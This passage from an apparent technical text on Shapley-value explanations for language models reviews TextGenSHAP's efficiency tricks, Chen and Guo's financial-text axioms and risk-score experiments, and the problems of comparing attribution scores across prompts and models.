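Many prompts are much longer than a list of ten symptoms. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) deals with questions that come with documents totaling up to 20,000 tokens. In one example, the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and the model may answer "Marie Curie" instead of "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" when some of the text is hidden.

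Nobody can list every possible answer in advance, so Enouen and colleagues treat the prompt's tokens as voters who elect an answer. A token gets credit for an answer when adding it raises that answer's probability. They use probabilities instead of log-probabilities so they can ignore answers the model never produces. They also drop the cases in which a token lowers an answer's probability, so the scores no longer have to add up to the change in output.

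Most of the speedup comes from scoring whole documents first, then sentences within the important documents, and then words within the important sentences. The method also stores earlier answers. For each new masked prompt, it checks in one step whether the model would give one of those answers again, and generates a new one only if the model wouldn't.

The tests used T5 models, an older family from Google, with ten documents per question and 100 sampled orders on one graphics processor:

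| Method | T5-large | T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 12.3 hours | 20.3 hours |
| Narrowing the search | 49 minutes | 1.96 hours |
| Narrowing and reusing answers | 10 minutes | 1.10 hours |

These times are for the strictest thresholds, which leave the fewest passages to examine. When only whole documents were scored, a model that encodes each passage separately took 8.5 seconds instead of more than five minutes, because the software could encode each passage once and reuse the result.

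Ten minutes per question is acceptable for studying a single answer but slow for building a word ranking from thousands. The narrowing also leaves gaps in the ranking, because words in passages that look unimportant never get their own scores. Reusing answers in this way requires access to the model's internals, which closed models don't give. Naudot and colleagues add that each call is more expensive with models that reason at length before answering.

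### Shapley values for financial text

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, instead score only a few well-chosen phrases. To hide a phrase, they replace it with neutral wording rather than a mask. In a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter, they hide "strong" by deleting it and "earnings" by changing it to "financial statement".

The first model is FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text. The score is its probability of "positive" minus its probability of "negative". The sentence scores 0.94 and its neutral version −0.04, and "strong" accounts for +0.95 of the 0.98 difference. Replacing "strong" with "stable" lowers the sentence's score to 0.87. "Stable" gets +0.57, and "earnings" rises from +0.05 to +0.34, since stability is good news mainly when it concerns earnings.

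Chen and Guo want explanations to agree with what a financial analyst would expect, and they turn these expectations into axioms. They prove that Shapley values with neutral replacements satisfy the following:

- If a word raises the output in every context, its score isn't negative.
- If one word always gives a higher output than another in the same place, it gets at least as high a score. "Strong" should therefore score at least as high as "stable".
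- If each step from a neutral word to a stronger one adds less than the last, so do the steps in the scores. The same holds for steps that add more each time.
- If showing one phrase and hiding another always gives a higher output than the reverse, the first phrase gets at least as high a score.
- If a word has a larger effect in one model than in another in every context, its score is at least as high in that model.

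These axioms all follow from the definition of a Shapley value as an average of differences between outputs. They are useful checks on how to read a score, but they are a weak argument for Shapley values in particular, because leaving out one word at a time also satisfies them all. Their conditions are also strict. For example, "good" raises the output in "good film" and lowers it in "not good film", so the first axiom does not determine the sign of its score.

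Another example uses BART-Large-MNLI, a general-purpose model, to assign companies to industries. Its probabilities for "technology" are simple enough to check by hand:

| Description | Probability of "technology" |
|---|---|
| a leading marketplace | 0.24 |
| a leading AI marketplace | 0.82 |
| a leading lending marketplace | 0.05 |
| a leading AI lending marketplace | 0.56 |

"AI" adds 0.58 without "lending" and 0.51 with it, so its Shapley value is the average, about +0.55. The value for "lending" is about −0.22. The same method helps diagnose a mistake in which the model gives a hedge fund a 64% probability of being a technology company and only 14% of being in finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" gets +0.50 for technology, while "trading strategies" gets only +0.06 for finance. Chen and Guo suggest training the model further on financial text.

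Their largest experiment asks GPT-5.2 to read the risk section of a company's annual report and write a risk score from 0 to 10. Each heading in the section is one player, which keeps the number of coalitions at 64 or 128. They repeated the calculation 30 times and averaged the results. Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022, the year before it collapsed, scored 10.0:

| Heading | Score | 95% interval |
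|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 3.92–4.15 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 2.65–2.85 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.94–1.10 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.93–1.08 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 0.89–1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0.20–0.25 |

Credit and market risk kept the same ranks in all 30 runs. The three middle headings often swapped places, as expected with such close scores. The intervals account only for the randomness of the model's answers, not for the wording of the request or the way the report divides its risks.

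Credit risk got the largest score, but Chen and Guo attribute the bank's failure to rising interest rates, which reduced the value of its bonds, and to customers withdrawing their deposits. Those are market and liquidity risks, so the result matches the failure less well than Chen and Guo say. GPT-5.2's training data may also have included information about the collapse.

Wells Fargo's report for 2024 also scored 10.0, the top of the scale. Once a few alarming headings have pushed the score close to 10, further headings can add little, however serious they are. A written score is also different from the model's own probabilities. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) makes this distinction for probabilities that a model states in its text.

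For the shoe company Crocs, Chen and Guo used the 2020 report as the replacement text for the 2021 report, so the scores show what changed. Financial and accounting risks got +2.80, reflecting the debt from an acquisition, and economic risks got −0.70 as the pandemic eased. The earlier report is a good baseline here because the question is about change. The method's main limit is the number of players, and Chen and Guo suggest grouping features in a hierarchy for longer inputs.

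### Comparing scores across prompts

Ranking words across many prompts makes sense only if every score measures an effect on the same output and on the same scale. Scores for film reviews meet this condition when they all measure effects on the log-odds of "positive". Scores for prompts with free-form answers usually don't meet it. In the translation, for example, "rapidly" changes the log-odds of "rápidamente" and "choice" changes those of "elección". Averaging such scores over many sentences would mostly show which English words have a clear Spanish counterpart.

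The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the Shapley values of a prompt's words tend to have a larger total when the answer is long. Dividing them by the number of answer tokens corrects for length, but values from different prompts still measure effects on different answers.

Chen and Guo compare the scores of "earnings" in the same sentence about two companies, which are +0.36 for Amazon and +0.61 for Coca-Cola. This comparison is fair because the word, its replacement and the scale are the same. But they also show that no axiom supports comparing different words in different models, such as "gross margin" in one and "earnings" in another. Each score depends partly on the output for the complete text, and the two complete texts are unrelated. Ranking words from unrelated prompts relies on this second kind of comparison.

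The choice of scale can decide which model looks more sensitive to part of a prompt. Lauziere and colleagues tested 8,192 prompts that all end in "3+2=" but differ in their instructions and worked examples. For each prompt, they divided the model's probability of answering "5" by its probability of answering "5" when given only "3+2=". That baseline was 0.38 for Mistral-7B and 0.22 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. On this scale, the wrong example "1+3=2" has an effect of −0.450 on Mistral and −0.745 on GPT-OSS. In probabilities, the effects are about −0.17 and −0.16, which are nearly equal. The effects are regression coefficients, which correlated with the Shapley values at 0.97 or above.

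*Investigating Linguistic Steering* (Malmqvist, 2026) ranks adjectives in a way that meets the condition. The players are 100 common adjectives, chosen at random, that an instruction can include or leave out. The value is 1 if the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Malmqvist scored the adjectives for each of five models on 285 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

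Every question has the same 100 players, so by additivity an adjective's average score across questions is its Shapley value for the average accuracy. This gives the signed mean a justification that it lacks for film reviews. However, Malmqvist ranks the adjectives by mean absolute score, which is not a Shapley value for the average accuracy.

Rank correlations between models from different families were close to zero, such as 0.123 between phi-3 and Llama-3-70b. Only the rankings for the two OpenAI models, o3 and gpt-4o-mini, were clearly correlated, at 0.440, but "academic" was among the most helpful adjectives for o3 and the most harmful one for gpt-4o-mini. On a second set of questions, the new rankings for phi-3 and Llama-3-70b each had a correlation of about zero with the same model's earlier ranking.

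Malmqvist concludes that each model and task has its own influential words, but noise could produce much of this pattern. Each question provides 200 coalitions for estimating 100 scores, and averaging absolute values prevents random errors from cancelling out. For phi-3, the top ten adjectives account for 13% of the total, compared with 10% if all 100 were equal. The two top-ten lists for each model share one adjective, as expected by chance. Running the same model twice on the same questions would show how much of the ranking is repeatable, but this is expensive at 57,000 calls per model.

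A follow-up with five adjectives per model is easier to trust because it has far fewer scores to estimate. It placed the instruction before the question, after it, or in a request to act as an expert with that quality. Malmqvist counts 9 of the 25 effects as changing direction in the expert version, though the table marks 10. All six adjectives whose original effect had a magnitude above 0.05 kept their direction in every version, including "zany", which lowered the accuracy of deepseek-r1 by 12 to 25 percentage points.
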